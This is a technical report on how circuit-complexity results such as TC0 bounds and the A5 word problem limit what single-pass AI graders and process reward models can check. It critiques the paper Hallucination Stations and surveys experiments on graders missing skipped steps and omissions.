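# What circuit-complexity theorems say about the reliability of AI graders

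## Graders, circuit classes and the point in dispute

An AI grader is a model that judges whether work is correct, or how good it is. The work may be an exam answer, a proof, a program or a plan, and its author is often another model. Language models produce fluent reasoning that is often wrong, and according to *Grading the Graders* (2026) the main remedy is to add a second mechanism that checks the first model's claims. Circuit complexity is the branch of theoretical computer science that sorts problems by the size and depth of the logic circuits that solve them. Nearly all current language models are built on a kind of neural network called a transformer, and in recent years researchers have used circuit complexity to prove limits on what a transformer can compute in one run through its layers. Grading is a computation, so these limits could in principle make some work impossible for a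 grader to judge reliably.

### What graders do, and in how many passes

Some graders score finished answers, either for a benchmark or to pick the best of several candidates to show a user. *Variation in Verification* (2025) studied the second use and found that success depended on the difficulty of the problem, the strength of the model that wrote the answer and the grader's own ability to solve such problems. Under some conditions, a larger grader brought no benefit. Other graders supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a wrong verdict does more lasting damage because training then pushes the model towards the kind of work the grader wrongly approved. Still others, called process reward models, check a solution step by step, and the written steps they read are called the trace.

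Much of the confidence in graders comes from the idea that checking is easier than doing. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the computational form of this idea to the distinction between P, the problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps, and NP, the problems whose solutions it can check in a reasonable number of steps. Nobody has proved that the two differ, though nearly everyone in the field expects that they do. A standard example is colouring a graph so that no two connected points share a colour, which is hard to do but easy to check. Yet *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023) found GPT-4 no better at verifying colourings than at producing them. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) examined GPT-4's errors in checking 500 proposed colourings and found that it typically claimed two points of the same colour were connected when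 they were not.

GPT-4 is an old model, but its failure to check graph colourings matters here because no circuit theorem explains it. Checking a colouring means comparing the colours at the two ends of every connection. These comparisons can all happen at once, which a transformer has the capacity to do. GPT-4 failed because of what it had learned, whereas the theorems concern tasks that a transformer could not do with any choice of weights.

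Those theorems apply to a single pass, so the first thing to establish about a grader is how many passes it makes. A single-pass grader runs through its layers once and gives its verdict without writing any reasoning first. A reasoning grader first writes a chain of thought. Each token it writes is fed back as input and adds another pass, which greatly extends what the grader can compute. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives process reward models that score a trace in one pass and Jev as examples of single-pass graders. Jev, which TypeSafe AI introduced in September 2026 for classification, routing, extraction and guardrails, returns a probability for each possible answer without writing anything first.

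### Circuits and their classes

A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates with no loops. Each gate computes a simple function of the bits that reach it, and the last gate outputs the answer. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) uses the standard measures of size, which is the number of gates, and depth, which is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Size corresponds to the total work, and depth to the time it would take if every gate fired as soon as its inputs were ready.

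A circuit accepts inputs of only one length. Theorists therefore study a circuit family, which has one circuit for each input length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n. In the three circuit classes below, size grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

| Class | Gates | Depth | A problem inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND and OR with any number of inputs, NOT | constant | adding two n-bit numbers |
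| TC0 | the same, plus majority gates | constant | parity: is the number of 1s odd? |
| NC1 | AND and OR with two inputs, NOT | grows as log n | evaluating a Boolean formula |
| P | any algorithm whose running time is at most a fixed power of n | no limit | the circuit value problem: given a circuit and its input bits, find the output |

A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, which lets a circuit count in a single layer. He and colleagues list multiplication, division and sorting among the problems in TC0, which allows these gates, so constant depth alone is no reason to think that a single-pass grader cannot check a long multiplication.

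Each class in the table contains the ones above it. AC0 is provably smaller than TC0, because parity and majority both lie outside AC0, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) recall in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, citing a 1984 proof. Parity is hard to compute with AND and OR gates because flipping any single input bit flips the answer. The remaining separations are conjectures. Complexity theorists widely believe that NC1 is not contained in TC0, but they have no proof, and Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that even whether TC0 equals P remains open. Anyone who argues that a single pass cannot perform some task in NC1 or P because a pass lies in TC0 is therefore relying on an unproved assumption. That assumption is about as secure as those behind everyday cryptography, but the argument should still state it.

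In this report, a computation is shallow if a constant-depth circuit family can perform it. That family is in TC0 unless stated otherwise. A task is serial if its steps depend on one another so that, as far as anyone knows, the circuit depth it needs grows with the size of the input.

### Why one pass is a shallow circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a circuit family in TC0 can compute whatever a given transformer computes in one pass, provided that the transformer has a fixed number of layers and stores every intermediate value in a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the number of input tokens.

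Their proof replaces the transformer with gates, one layer at a time, using only two devices. The first is a lookup table. A function that reads c log n bits has only n^c possible inputs, since 2^(c log n) = n^c. A circuit can compute it with one AND gate for each possible input and, for each output bit, an OR gate that combines the AND gates for the inputs that make that bit 1. Including the NOT gates, this takes three levels and roughly n^c gates. The construction works for any function with an input this short, so training cannot avoid the result, because better weights change the table's entries but not its depth.

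The other device is a circuit that adds n short numbers approximately, which majority-type gates can do in some constant depth s. The addition is necessary because of attention, the operation by which each position in a transformer takes a weighted average over the other positions. Within a layer, the circuit first looks up a score for each pair of positions (depth 3) and adds the scores to get a normalising constant (depth s). It looks up each weighted value (3), adds those (s), and finally looks up the result of the layer's remaining arithmetic (3). A layer therefore costs 9 + 2s. A transformer with L layers, plus 3 for turning tokens into vectors at the start, costs

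3 + (9 + 2s)L.

The input length n does not appear in this formula. A longer submission makes the circuit wider and leaves its depth where it was.

Merrill and Sabharwal also proved a stronger version, in which a machine with very little memory can print the circuit for any n. Theorists care about this restriction because without it, a circuit family can have an arbitrary answer wired in for each input length, and can therefore decide some problems that no algorithm solves.

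*What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues) explains why log n bits are used. With a constant number of bits, a position cannot spread its attention evenly over a long enough text, because each weight rounds down to zero. Real models do use a constant number, commonly 16. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the 16-bit format of Meta's Llama 2 has no number strictly between 256 and 258, so the model cannot attend evenly over 257 tokens.

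They proved a tighter bound for transformers of constant precision, placing one pass in AC0. If the model rounds after every addition, a running total can take only a fixed number of values, so summing works like a finite automaton whose states are those values. Rounded addition also preserves order, so if one running total is at least as large as another, it stays so after the same number is added to both. An automaton with this property cannot cycle through states, as it would need to do to track whether a count is odd or even, and earlier results place such automata in AC0. A pass of constant precision therefore cannot compute parity on long enough inputs, and this result doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture.

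For logarithmic precision, Merrill and Sabharwal's argument in effect assumes that rounding happens once, after the whole sum, whereas hardware rounds at each step. Li and colleagues proved the same TC0 bound with step-by-step rounding for fixed-point numbers but left the floating-point case open. They also showed that transformers whose internal vectors may widen with the input can compute everything in TC0, or everything in AC0 if precision is constant. A much smaller class is therefore unlikely to cover all such models.

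### A running example: sixty orientations

A regular dodecahedron, the solid with twelve five-sided faces, has 60 rotations that leave it looking the same when its faces are unlabeled. These rotations form the group A5. Suppose a submission lists n of them in order and gives the solid's final orientation, one of 60 that can be told apart when the faces are labeled. The grader must decide whether that orientation is correct.

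Computing the final orientation from the list of rotations is the A5 word problem. He and colleagues gave language models a version of it in ordinary words. The prompt gives the starting orientation, the rotations in order, and a table of where each rotation takes each orientation, and the model names the final one. A blind guess is right one time in 60. A grader chooses between only two verdicts, so if half of the claims are right, guessing is right half the time.

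Grading a submitted answer to this task takes almost as much depth as solving it. If a shallow grader never erred on the task, 60 copies of it could run side by side, one for each orientation that the submission might have claimed, and only the copy with the true orientation would accept. The copies multiply the size by 60 and add a small fixed amount of depth, so a perfect shallow grader would yield a perfect shallow solver. He and colleagues make this point about any trace that gives only its conclusion. The argument requires few enough possible conclusions to try them all at once. It therefore works for 60 orientations but not for graph colourings, because their number grows exponentially with the size of the graph.

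The obvious way for a solver to compose n rotations is to multiply them one after another. Each multiplication needs the result of the one before, so the depth is n − 1, or seven for eight rotations. A chain of thought works this way, with one step for each token or group of tokens.

A quicker method multiplies neighboring rotations in parallel, which works because grouping does not affect the product as long as the order stays the same. With eight rotations, the first round combines the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. This leaves four rotations, then two after the next round, then one. The multiplications form a balanced tree of depth log2 n, so 1,024 rotations take ten rounds, compared with 1,023 steps when multiplying them one at a time. Each multiplication is a lookup in a fixed 60 × 60 table, so a small circuit of fixed depth can do it, and the whole tree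 fits in NC1.

Counting is faster still, where it works. Suppose the object turns only about a single axis, by multiples of 6 degrees. It again has 60 orientations, but the order of the turns no longer matters, so one can add them up and discard complete revolutions. Wide counting gates do this in constant depth for any n. Adding up the turns does not work for the dodecahedron, because two turns about different axes generally produce a different orientation when their order is reversed.

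A problem can depend on order without being serial. A group is solvable if it breaks down into layers within which order doesn't matter, and a fixed number of rounds of counting then gives the product of any list of its elements. He and colleagues use a solvable group, A4 × Z5, as a comparison for A5, which also has 60 elements but is not solvable. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that a very shallow translation turns any problem in NC1 into a product of elements of A5, so the A5 word problem is in TC0 if and only if TC0 and NC1 are equal. If the two classes differ, as conjectured, every transformer of the kind Merrill and Sabharwal describe will, at some length, misjudge some list of rotations when it must answer in one pass.

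### Two readings of the same theorems

Neither camp disputes the proofs. The sceptical reading draws on *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay against the claim that computational complexity will keep AI weak. The essay argues that complexity results leave out constant factors, usually describe the worst case, and concern exact, fully general solutions, whereas working systems can approximate and need only handle the inputs that actually occur. The travelling salesman problem is intractable in theory, but by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the optimum. The argument applies readily to graders, though the essay is not about them. A model with billions of weights is enormous relative to a forty-step solution. It meets ordinary submissions far more often than inputs built to defeat it, and a rule of thumb that gives the right verdict 99 times in 100 may be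 all that its users need. Ten rounds of pairing are enough for 1,024 rotations, and many current models have several times that many layers. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that their negative results are asymptotic and that transformers may solve the same problems easily when n is small.

Those who take the limits as a warning can cite a text that deals with graders directly. It argues that a one-pass model, however it is trained, cannot exceed a serial task's ceiling, which is the best accuracy that any shallow circuit of a stated depth and size can reach. For the A5 word problem, it puts the ceiling at guessing, given the conjecture and long enough inputs. It applies the same reasoning to process reward models. Such a model can grade a step that follows by shallow computation from the problem and a bounded number of earlier steps, such as a new orientation that follows from the previous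 one and the next rotation. But when a trace skips a stretch of serial work, a one-pass grader would have to redo that work to judge the result, and it lacks the depth to do so. Changing the architecture may not help, since Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any design parallel enough to train at massive scale will have similar limits.

Strobl and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the theorems concern only unrealistic input lengths: practical lengths keep growing, and trained transformers have failed to learn parity on strings of 2 to 50 bits. The second reply is weaker than it seems. Parity is in TC0, and the same survey lists a transformer that computes it with weights set by hand. The trained models presumably failed because such weights are hard to find through training. The experiment therefore shows that a trained transformer can fail on short inputs, but not that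 a depth limit caused the failure.

The sceptics' analogy also has a weakness. Most of the examples in *Complexity no Bar to AI* concern running time, and users can often deal with a slow system by waiting longer or buying more processors. Neither helps a single-pass grader, which applies the same number of layers to a submission of ten thousand steps as to one of ten. Extra processors can add width, but the grader is short of depth. This difference does not affect the sceptics' arguments about typical inputs and good heuristics. It also does not affect their argument about size, since the theorems hold only for sufficiently large n and do not by themselves fix the length at which a particular model must fail.

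## Reading the theorem: what it assumes and which graders it covers

### What the quantifiers leave open

Assume that NC1 is not contained in TC0. With every quantifier written out, the impossibility result for the A5 word problem is then:

For every depth d and exponent s, there are infinitely many lengths n at which every circuit of depth at most d and size at most n^s gets at least one list of n rotations wrong.

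The circuit's depth and size are fixed first, so the bad lengths may depend on both. The first bad length can be much greater for a deeper or larger circuit, and He and colleagues explicitly allow for this when they define serial tasks.

The theorem does not give the first length at which a circuit family fails. A family stays in TC0 when finitely many of its circuits are replaced, however large the replacements, because a big enough constant in the size bound covers them. One could hard-code the correct answer to every list of up to a million rotations, and the family would still be in TC0. Under the theorem, the first failure could therefore come at 30 rotations or beyond a million.

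For the word problem, the infinitely many bad lengths cannot all be isolated ones that a user could avoid. A circuit that handles 500 rotations also handles 300, because the user can fill the other 200 places with the rotation that leaves the solid where it is. If every stretch from n to n² contained a good length, this padding would cover all the lengths in between, and the whole task would lie in TC0. So some stretches from n to n² must contain only bad lengths.

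The theorem also leaves open how many inputs a grader gets wrong. There are 60^20, or about 3.7 × 10^35, lists of 20 rotations, and a grader that misjudged just one of them would count as failing at n = 20, though no user would notice. He and colleagues point out that when a task is hard only in this worst-case sense, a shallow circuit can succeed on all but a vanishing fraction of inputs. Limits on average accuracy need separate theorems, which exist for A5.

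### One grader has no growth rate

The theorem is about circuit families, but a deployed grader is a single circuit. It has fixed weights, a fixed number of bits per value and a limit on how much text it can read, called its context window. It can therefore receive only finitely many inputs, so there is no growth rate to classify. *Perfect diffusion is TC0* (Liu, 2025) explains that complexity theory studies families because any single circuit is equivalent to a lookup table.

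Calling a particular grader "a TC0 model" therefore places it in an imagined series of ever larger graders, and the theorist chooses the series. A 48-layer model that reads up to 1,000 rotations fits a series in which every member has 48 layers, and the TC0 bound covers that series. It fits equally well in a series where the number of layers grows in proportion to log n. Models in that series have enough layers to combine rotations in pairs, as in the balanced tree, so the bound no longer applies. The right series depends on how many layers engineers add when they lengthen the context window.

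A sceptic can go further and argue that nothing follows from the theorem, since every real grader is finite. The lookup table seems to support this, because at any single length a table like those in Merrill and Sabharwal's proof solves the task perfectly in about three levels of gates. A limit on depth alone therefore excludes nothing, and a limit on size alone excludes little more, since multiplying the rotations one after another takes only n − 1 small lookups. Even "polynomial size" is no restriction at one length if the exponent is free, because 20^28 is already larger than 60^20. He and colleagues therefore fix both the depth and the exponent before they define a ceiling.

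With both fixed, a grader can't get around the theorem just because the problem is finite. A lookup table for n rotations needs 60^n entries, which for n = 20 is the same 3.7 × 10^35 as before. A grader with a trillion weights, if it could use one for each entry, would have room for every list of six rotations (47 billion) but not for every list of seven (2.8 trillion). A grader therefore can't have memorised the answers for 20 rotations and has to compose the rotations, which takes depth.

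Using more rounds of lookup greatly reduces the number of table entries, however. A circuit can split the 20 rotations into five blocks of four, look up the product of each block, then look up the product of the five results. These two rounds need about 840 million entries in total. Multiplying in pairs takes five rounds and needs 19 tables of 3,600 entries each, or 68,400 in total. With only two rounds, the tables still become enormous as the list grows. For 1,000 rotations, they would have to cover blocks of about 32, with nearly 10^57 entries per table. These counts are for one kind of circuit, and a cleverer circuit might be smaller, so they do not prove that any grader must fail. But they show that a limit on a real grader would have to state the number of layers, the number of gates and the input length together.

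### A checklist for impossibility claims

Before applying a published limit to a grader, a reader can check six things.

| Assumption | What to look for | Why it matters for a grader |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | a constant number of bits, or a number that grows with log n | parity is out of reach of one pass at constant precision but not at logarithmic precision |
| Depth | the same number of layers at every length, or more layers for longer inputs | a limit for fixed depth does not cover a model that repeats its layers more often on longer inputs |
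| Uniformity | one recipe for all lengths, or a separate circuit for each | a limit on separate circuits also covers graders tuned to a single length |
| Status | proved outright, or conditional on a conjecture | parity is provably outside AC0; A5 is outside TC0 only if NC1 is |
| Passes | one, a fixed number, or a number that grows with the input | a fixed number of passes is still shallow |
| Success | correct on every input, or a stated accuracy on stated inputs | a limit on perfect grading permits a grader that is almost always right |

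A grader uses the same weights at every input length, so it is covered by a limit on non-uniform circuit families, which may use a different circuit for each length. But this limit requires a stronger conjecture than one on uniform families, because it assumes that NC1 contains problems that even these more flexible circuits cannot solve.

The row on passes also covers graders that run a transformer more than once. He and colleagues proved that any procedure that runs a transformer a constant number of times is a shallow circuit, even if it makes random choices. The theorem therefore applies to a panel of five single-pass graders that takes a majority vote, and to a grader that reads its own first verdict and then gives a second. Voting may cancel out some careless errors, but it does not make the panel's depth grow with the submission.

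More passes do not always help, even when their number has no fixed limit. Diffusion language models start from noise and refine a text over many steps, and the user can choose how many. Liu proved that if the network inside such a model computes the ideal correction exactly, the model can solve only problems in TC0, even with infinitely many steps. This is because a fixed number of steps, however long the text, brings the output close to its final form, and later steps make only small changes. Liu also showed that if the corrections can be arbitrary, a diffusion process can be built to simulate any computer. Trained diffusion models fall between these two cases. Liu conjectures, but has not proved, that the TC0 limit also applies to models whose corrections are good but imperfect.

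### Sikka and Sikka: the cost of one token

Sikka and Sikka (2025) claim in *Hallucination Stations* that language models, including those used as graders, cannot carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity or verify that others have carried them out correctly. They count total operations rather than circuit depth. For a prompt of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, they assume the model performs on the order of N²·d operations, whatever the prompt asks. They infer that if a task needs more operations than this, the model will get it wrong.

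The paper gives three examples. Listing every string of k tokens from a set of n takes n^k steps. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the schoolbook method takes on the order of n³ steps. The third example is verifying a solution to the travelling salesman problem. To confirm that a proposed route is the shortest, a checker without shortcuts must compare it with all (n − 1)!/2 routes, or about 10^17 for 20 cities. The theorem states that a model will "unavoidably hallucinate" when its prompt contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, where n is less than N. The proof cites the time hierarchy theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns (1965), which guarantees that a sufficiently larger time budget makes some additional problems solvable.

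The main problem is that N²·d covers at most the computation for one token. In a Lobsters thread on *Hallucination Stations*, the commenter hwayne compares the argument to claiming that a processor cannot sort a list because it does only a constant amount of work per clock cycle. A model performs one pass per token, so its total work grows with the number of tokens it writes. *LLMs and computation complexity*, a forum post that starts from the same limit per token, avoids this mistake. It accepts that a model can solve harder classes of problems by showing its work, and objects only that running an algorithm one token at a time is very inefficient. By the checklist, Sikka and Sikka have proved at most a result about one pass and applied it to many.

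They anticipate this objection and give two reasons for thinking, "intuitively", that reasoning models do not escape the limit. The first is that each step can still do only the same limited amount of computation. But an algorithm consists of small steps, so a limit on each step does not limit what they can compute together. The second is that the token budget for reasoning is far too small for many tasks. That is true of a search through 10^17 routes, but the argument does not apply to tasks that fit within the budget.

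As evidence they cite *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which researchers at Apple found that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on puzzles beyond a certain complexity. The models also reasoned less on the hardest puzzles while they still had tokens left, so an exhausted token budget does not fully explain the collapse. One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, whose solution takes 2^n − 1 moves for n disks. Writing out the solution therefore takes exponentially many steps. A grader who receives the finished list can replay it in one step per move, or 1,023 steps for ten disks.

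Sikka and Sikka's argument about verification also confuses solving with checking. They reason that if a task takes n³ steps, verifying its result will in general take at least as many. The commenter hwayne objects that a problem can be slow to solve and quick to verify, and Sikka and Sikka's own example of matrix multiplication supports the objection. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to check a claimed product C of matrices A and B without multiplying them. The checker picks a random vector r of 0s and 1s and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes on the order of n² steps. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so 20 repetitions let an error through less than once in a million. The objection is weaker against the travelling salesman example, because confirming that no shorter route exists does seem to be hard. Even there, a standard method from the 1960s takes only about n²·2^n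 steps, some 400 million for 20 cities. Sikka and Sikka reach 10^17 by excluding such shortcuts.

The theorem also fails by the paper's own measure of computation. It uses n for the size of the task and N for the number of tokens in the prompt, and for matrices N is much larger than n. Two 100 × 100 matrices contain 20,000 numbers, so a prompt that includes them has at least 20,000 tokens, and N² is at least 400 million before multiplying by d. Schoolbook matrix multiplication takes only one million multiplications. By the paper's measure, the model can do at least 400 times as much computation as the task needs, yet the theorem implies that it must fail.

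The estimate N²·d is too low for short prompts. Sikka and Sikka report that a small Llama model with about 3 billion weights performs 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt. Nearly all of these come from the weights, since one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token already makes about 102 billion. The N²·d term is around a million per layer. In the theorem, "hallucinate" also covers correct answers when the model did not carry out the task properly, so a grader could return the right verdict every time and still count as hallucinating.

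Futurism's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* notes that the paper has not been peer reviewed. It also quotes Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, who limits the claim to a "pure LLM" and says developers can build components around the model that overcome the limitation. The paper acknowledges that several models working together can do more than one. The broader claim has spread more widely. Financial Express' *The ceiling problem*, an opinion column, repeats that a transformer performs a finite amount of computation for each response but omits that the amount grows with the length of the response.

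A grader that answers with a single token still faces a limit, because it does all its computation in one pass. No choice of weights lets it perform a check that needs more operations than that pass contains. This limit does not depend on any conjecture about TC0 and NC1. The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that such checks exist, but it does not show that any particular check, such as confirming a matrix product, is one of them.

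Total work is also the wrong measure for many serial tasks. Checking 1,000 rotations one after another takes 999 table lookups, while the small Llama model performs more than 6 billion operations for every token it reads. The model does far more arithmetic than the task needs, but it may not have enough layers to do the lookups in order. Matrix multiplication, by contrast, takes a lot of work, but each entry of the product is a separate sum of products, so a TC0 circuit can compute them all at the same time in constant depth.

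## Measuring how much serial work a grading task leaves to the grader

The same problem can be easy or hard for a single-pass grader, depending on the depth of the computation the submission leaves out. A solver who writes down intermediate results has already done some of the serial work, and the grader only has to check it.

### Three submissions for one list of rotations

Suppose a solver applies 1,000 rotations to the dodecahedron. The solver could hand in a complete trace, which gives the orientation after every rotation; a partial trace, which gives it after every tenth rotation; or a bare answer, which gives only the final orientation.

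A complete trace makes grading shallow. For each rotation, the grader looks up the result of applying it to the orientation written before it, then compares that result with the orientation written after it. The lookups can all run in parallel because the grader reads each earlier orientation from the trace instead of computing it. One AND gate then accepts the trace if every comparison succeeded. A proof by He and colleagues uses a check of this kind, which is sufficient by induction. The starting orientation is known, so if the first step passes, the first written orientation is correct. If the second step also passes, the second orientation is correct, and so on to the end.

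Each check tests only whether an orientation follows from the previous one, not whether it is correct. If the solver makes a single mistake, at step 300, every orientation from there on is wrong, but only the check at step 300 fails. That one failure is enough for the AND gate to reject the trace.

With a partial trace, the grader has to work out, for each block, what ten rotations do to the starting orientation. Combining the rotations in pairs takes four rounds of lookups. The grader can process all the blocks at once, so four rounds are enough however long the list is, and grading is still shallow.

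| What the solver hands in | Lookups for 1,000 rotations | Rounds for 1,000 rotations | Rounds for 1,000,000 rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| every orientation | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| every tenth orientation | 1,000 | 4 | 4 |
| only the final orientation | 1,000 | 10 | 20 |

All three cases take the same total work and differ only in the number of rounds. These counts are for combining rotations in pairs, but if the conjecture holds, no shallow method can grade bare answers of every length.

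The serial work left to the grader depends more on the longest gap between written orientations than on how many are written down. A solver who always gives ten evenly spaced orientations leaves gaps of 100 rotations in a list of 1,000 and gaps of 100,000 in a list of a million. As the list grows, checking that submission becomes as serial as checking a bare answer.

A trained model can fail to cross a gap between written steps even when the gap is shallow in theory. He and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to solve the A5 word problem while writing only some of the intermediate products. Models that wrote every product reached perfect accuracy, but those that wrote every second product did no better than guessing. Depth cannot explain this, since models of the same size could follow about 30 rotations in one pass when training gave them the correct product at every position. More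 likely, training with fewer intermediate targets failed to find weights that work. The experiment tested solvers, though, and confirming a short gap might be easier for a grader than crossing one is for a solver.

### When grading an answer amounts to finding it

The argument that a perfect shallow grader of bare answers would yield a shallow solver extends to graders that make mistakes. Let a be the rate at which the grader accepts the right orientation, and b the average rate at which it accepts a wrong one. Now build a guesser from it. The guesser picks one of the 60 orientations at random and shows it to the grader. If the grader accepts, the guesser answers with that orientation, and otherwise it picks one of the other 59 at random. It is right with probability

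a/60 + (59/60) × (1 − b)/59 = 1/60 + (a − b)/60.

If the grader is shallow, so is the guesser. Given the conjecture and long enough random lists, a shallow guesser cannot beat the 1/60 success rate of random guessing by more than a negligible amount. The rates a and b must therefore be almost equal. Such a grader accepts right and wrong orientations about equally often, so its verdict gives almost no information about whether an orientation is right.

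Trying all m possible answers at once takes m copies of the grader, and the guesser's advantage shrinks to (a − b)/m. A yes-or-no question requires two copies. A question from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest that researchers often use to test models, requires 1,000 because the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. When m grows exponentially with the size of the problem, the copies no longer fit in a circuit of polynomial size, and the advantage is too small to produce a contradiction.

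Grading a proposed factorization appears to be much easier than finding one. Given two proposed factors of a 2,048-bit number, a grader multiplies them and compares the product with the number, which a TC0 circuit can do. Finding the factors by brute force would take about 2^1,024 copies of this grader. Nobody knows how to find them with a shallow circuit of polynomial size, or even with a polynomial-time algorithm on an ordinary computer, but nobody has proved that either is impossible.

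If the task asks for prime factors, the grader must also confirm that each factor is prime, and no TC0 method for this is known. Checking a standard certificate of primality involves raising numbers to very large powers by repeated squaring, which is serial when done from scratch. Here too, the solver can do the serial work, by writing out every intermediate result. The grader can then check each line with one multiplication and one division, both of which are in TC0.

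These limits don't apply to a grader that has the correct answer in its prompt. It only has to compare two answers, and that usually takes little serial work, however much it took to find the correct one. Many benchmarks grade final answers this way, so a reader should check whether the grader receives a reference answer before applying a circuit theorem.

### Process reward models and the Locality theorem

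*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines a process reward model as a classifier that reads the question and the first few steps of a solution and estimates the probability that those steps contain an error. A step counts as an error if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. Each label applies to the whole solution so far, because it is unclear what it would mean for a step that builds on an earlier mistake to be correct. For a complete trace of rotations, a shallow circuit can compute these labels, since the solution so far contains an error exactly when at least one of its local checks fails.

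He and colleagues derive their conclusion about process reward models from their Locality theorem, which concerns a model that writes a chain of thought and then answers. They define a decoder as a shallow circuit, possibly with random choices, that reads the problem and the finished chain and predicts the correct answer. The theorem states that for every transformer there are a fixed depth and size at which the best decoder is at least as accurate as the transformer. The proof is that the model produces its answer in one pass over the problem and the chain, and that pass is itself a decoder. All the serial work must therefore be finished by the time the chain ends. If someone replaces the chain with filler, the best decoder's accuracy drops to the task's ceiling.

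Their experiments are consistent with this. They cut short the chains of thought that Qwen3-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, had written for problems from the 2024 AIME, and made it answer immediately. With 25, 50 and 75% of its chain, the model answered 13, 33 and 60% of the problems correctly, and the part they kept already contained the correct answer for 16, 38 and 68%. Shuffling the sentences of complete chains changed accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points across the models and benchmarks they tried, which suggests that the last pass mostly finds the sentence that states the answer.

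Their condition for process reward models is that each step follow by shallow computation from the problem and a bounded number of earlier steps. This condition rests on the result that one pass is a shallow circuit, which is more basic than the Locality theorem, and on the argument that a grader for a problem with few possible answers can be used to solve it. The Locality theorem alone does not imply the condition, because it is about reading an answer off a chain. If a chain contains only the correct final orientation, a decoder can read the answer from it perfectly, but a grader that must decide whether the orientation is correct still has to solve the whole problem.

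Limiting how many earlier steps a step can depend on is also stricter than necessary. A step can depend on any number of earlier steps as long as a shallow circuit can compute it from them. For example, the last line of an invoice may be the sum of all the lines above it, and a TC0 circuit can add them all at once.

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) reports that most methods split a solution into steps at line breaks or other fixed markers, and that the field has no principled way to decide where a step begins and ends. One step may therefore contain a single subtraction, while the next gives the result of a page of unwritten work. *Mind the Gap* (2025) defines a thought leap as a pair of neighbouring steps in which the second does not follow completely from the first, and repairs it by inserting steps until every neighbouring pair is complete. A serial gap is a thought leap whose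 missing steps form a chain too deep for the grader to compute in one pass. Many leaps are not serial gaps, so each kind of grading task has to be checked for them separately.

### Where the gap lies in four grading jobs

A written proof can leave gaps between consecutive statements, and how hard a gap is to fill depends on what the writer skipped. Multiplying out a long expression is shallow work. A line such as "applying this rule 500 times gives 7" hides serial work unless the rule has a shortcut. "It is easy to see that" may hide an idea, and the grader then has to search for the missing argument among exponentially many candidates. That search is a different difficulty from serial depth. A proof in a formal language, where each line cites the rule and the earlier lines it uses, leaves no gaps, so a checker can treat it like a complete trace of rotations. But *Catch It Where It Happens*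 (2026) points out that local checks cannot establish that a solution addresses the right problem, follows a sound strategy or starts from valid premises.

When a grader judges a program without running it, the serial work left to it is the entire run. A dozen lines of code can loop over a million rotations, and the code contains none of the intermediate orientations. Predicting what a program outputs after a polynomial number of steps is as hard as any problem in P, so this work can be deeper than that of the A5 word problem. A log of every change to every variable would spare the grader this serial work, because it could check all the entries at once. For each entry, it would find the latest earlier values of the variables involved and confirm that the instruction produces the new value. The grader can find some defects, such as a misspelt variable name, without working through the run.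 Even a complete log would not let it decide for every program whether the program gives the right output on all possible inputs, because no algorithm can do that.

An ordinary ledger has no serial gap, even without running balances. The closing balance is the opening balance plus a sum, which TC0 circuits can compute directly. Monthly interest rounded to the nearest cent creates one, because each rounding depends on the previous month's balance, and there is no obvious way to compute all the months at once. Writing down each month-end balance removes the gap.

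The amount of serial work needed to check a game record can depend on its notation. Suppose a grader has to confirm the final position of a chess game from a list of moves. If each move names the piece and its starting and landing squares, the last move that touched a square determines what stands there, and the grader can look this up for all 64 squares at the same time. It can use the same kind of lookup to confirm that each named piece was on its listed starting square. If the record gives only the two squares, the grader has to trace each piece back through every square it has occupied. This is serial in the worst case, because a long enough record can encode any list of rotations of the dodecahedron. The group of these rotations, A5, is also the group of even rearrangements of five objects, and players can rearrange five different pieces among five squares in a bounded number of moves.

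For most essays, nobody has identified a serial gap. A ceiling requires a correct verdict for every input, and readers disagree about essays. A panel's average mark could serve as the correct verdict, but nobody has shown that predicting it takes more depth for longer essays. If an essay contains a calculation or a timeline, grading that part resembles grading a ledger.

Graders of prose still have trouble with missing content. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight AI judge designs on flawed clinical notes, each paired with a clean version. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at telling the two apart when the flaw was added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission. To find an omission, a judge has to check the note for each fact in the source. These checks can run in parallel, so lack of depth does not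 explain the low scores.

### How graders treat work with missing steps

The most direct evidence on skipped steps comes from *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026). Madiraju deleted one required step from each of a set of worked solutions to grade-school word problems, then asked four open-weight models of 2 to 26 billion parameters whether the answer followed. The models passed between 78% and 99% of the solutions with a missing step. They flagged at most 3.3% of intact solutions, so deleting a step made little difference to most of the models. The largest model flagged 4.7% of the solutions with a missing step but 29.3% of solutions with an invented fact.

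These numbers show that the models were insensitive to gaps, which is different from accepting wrong answers. Madiraju acknowledges that a judge may reasonably pass a solution when it can infer the missing step from the rest. The 3-billion-parameter model's result means little because the model answered "valid" to 148 of 150 items in one comparison.

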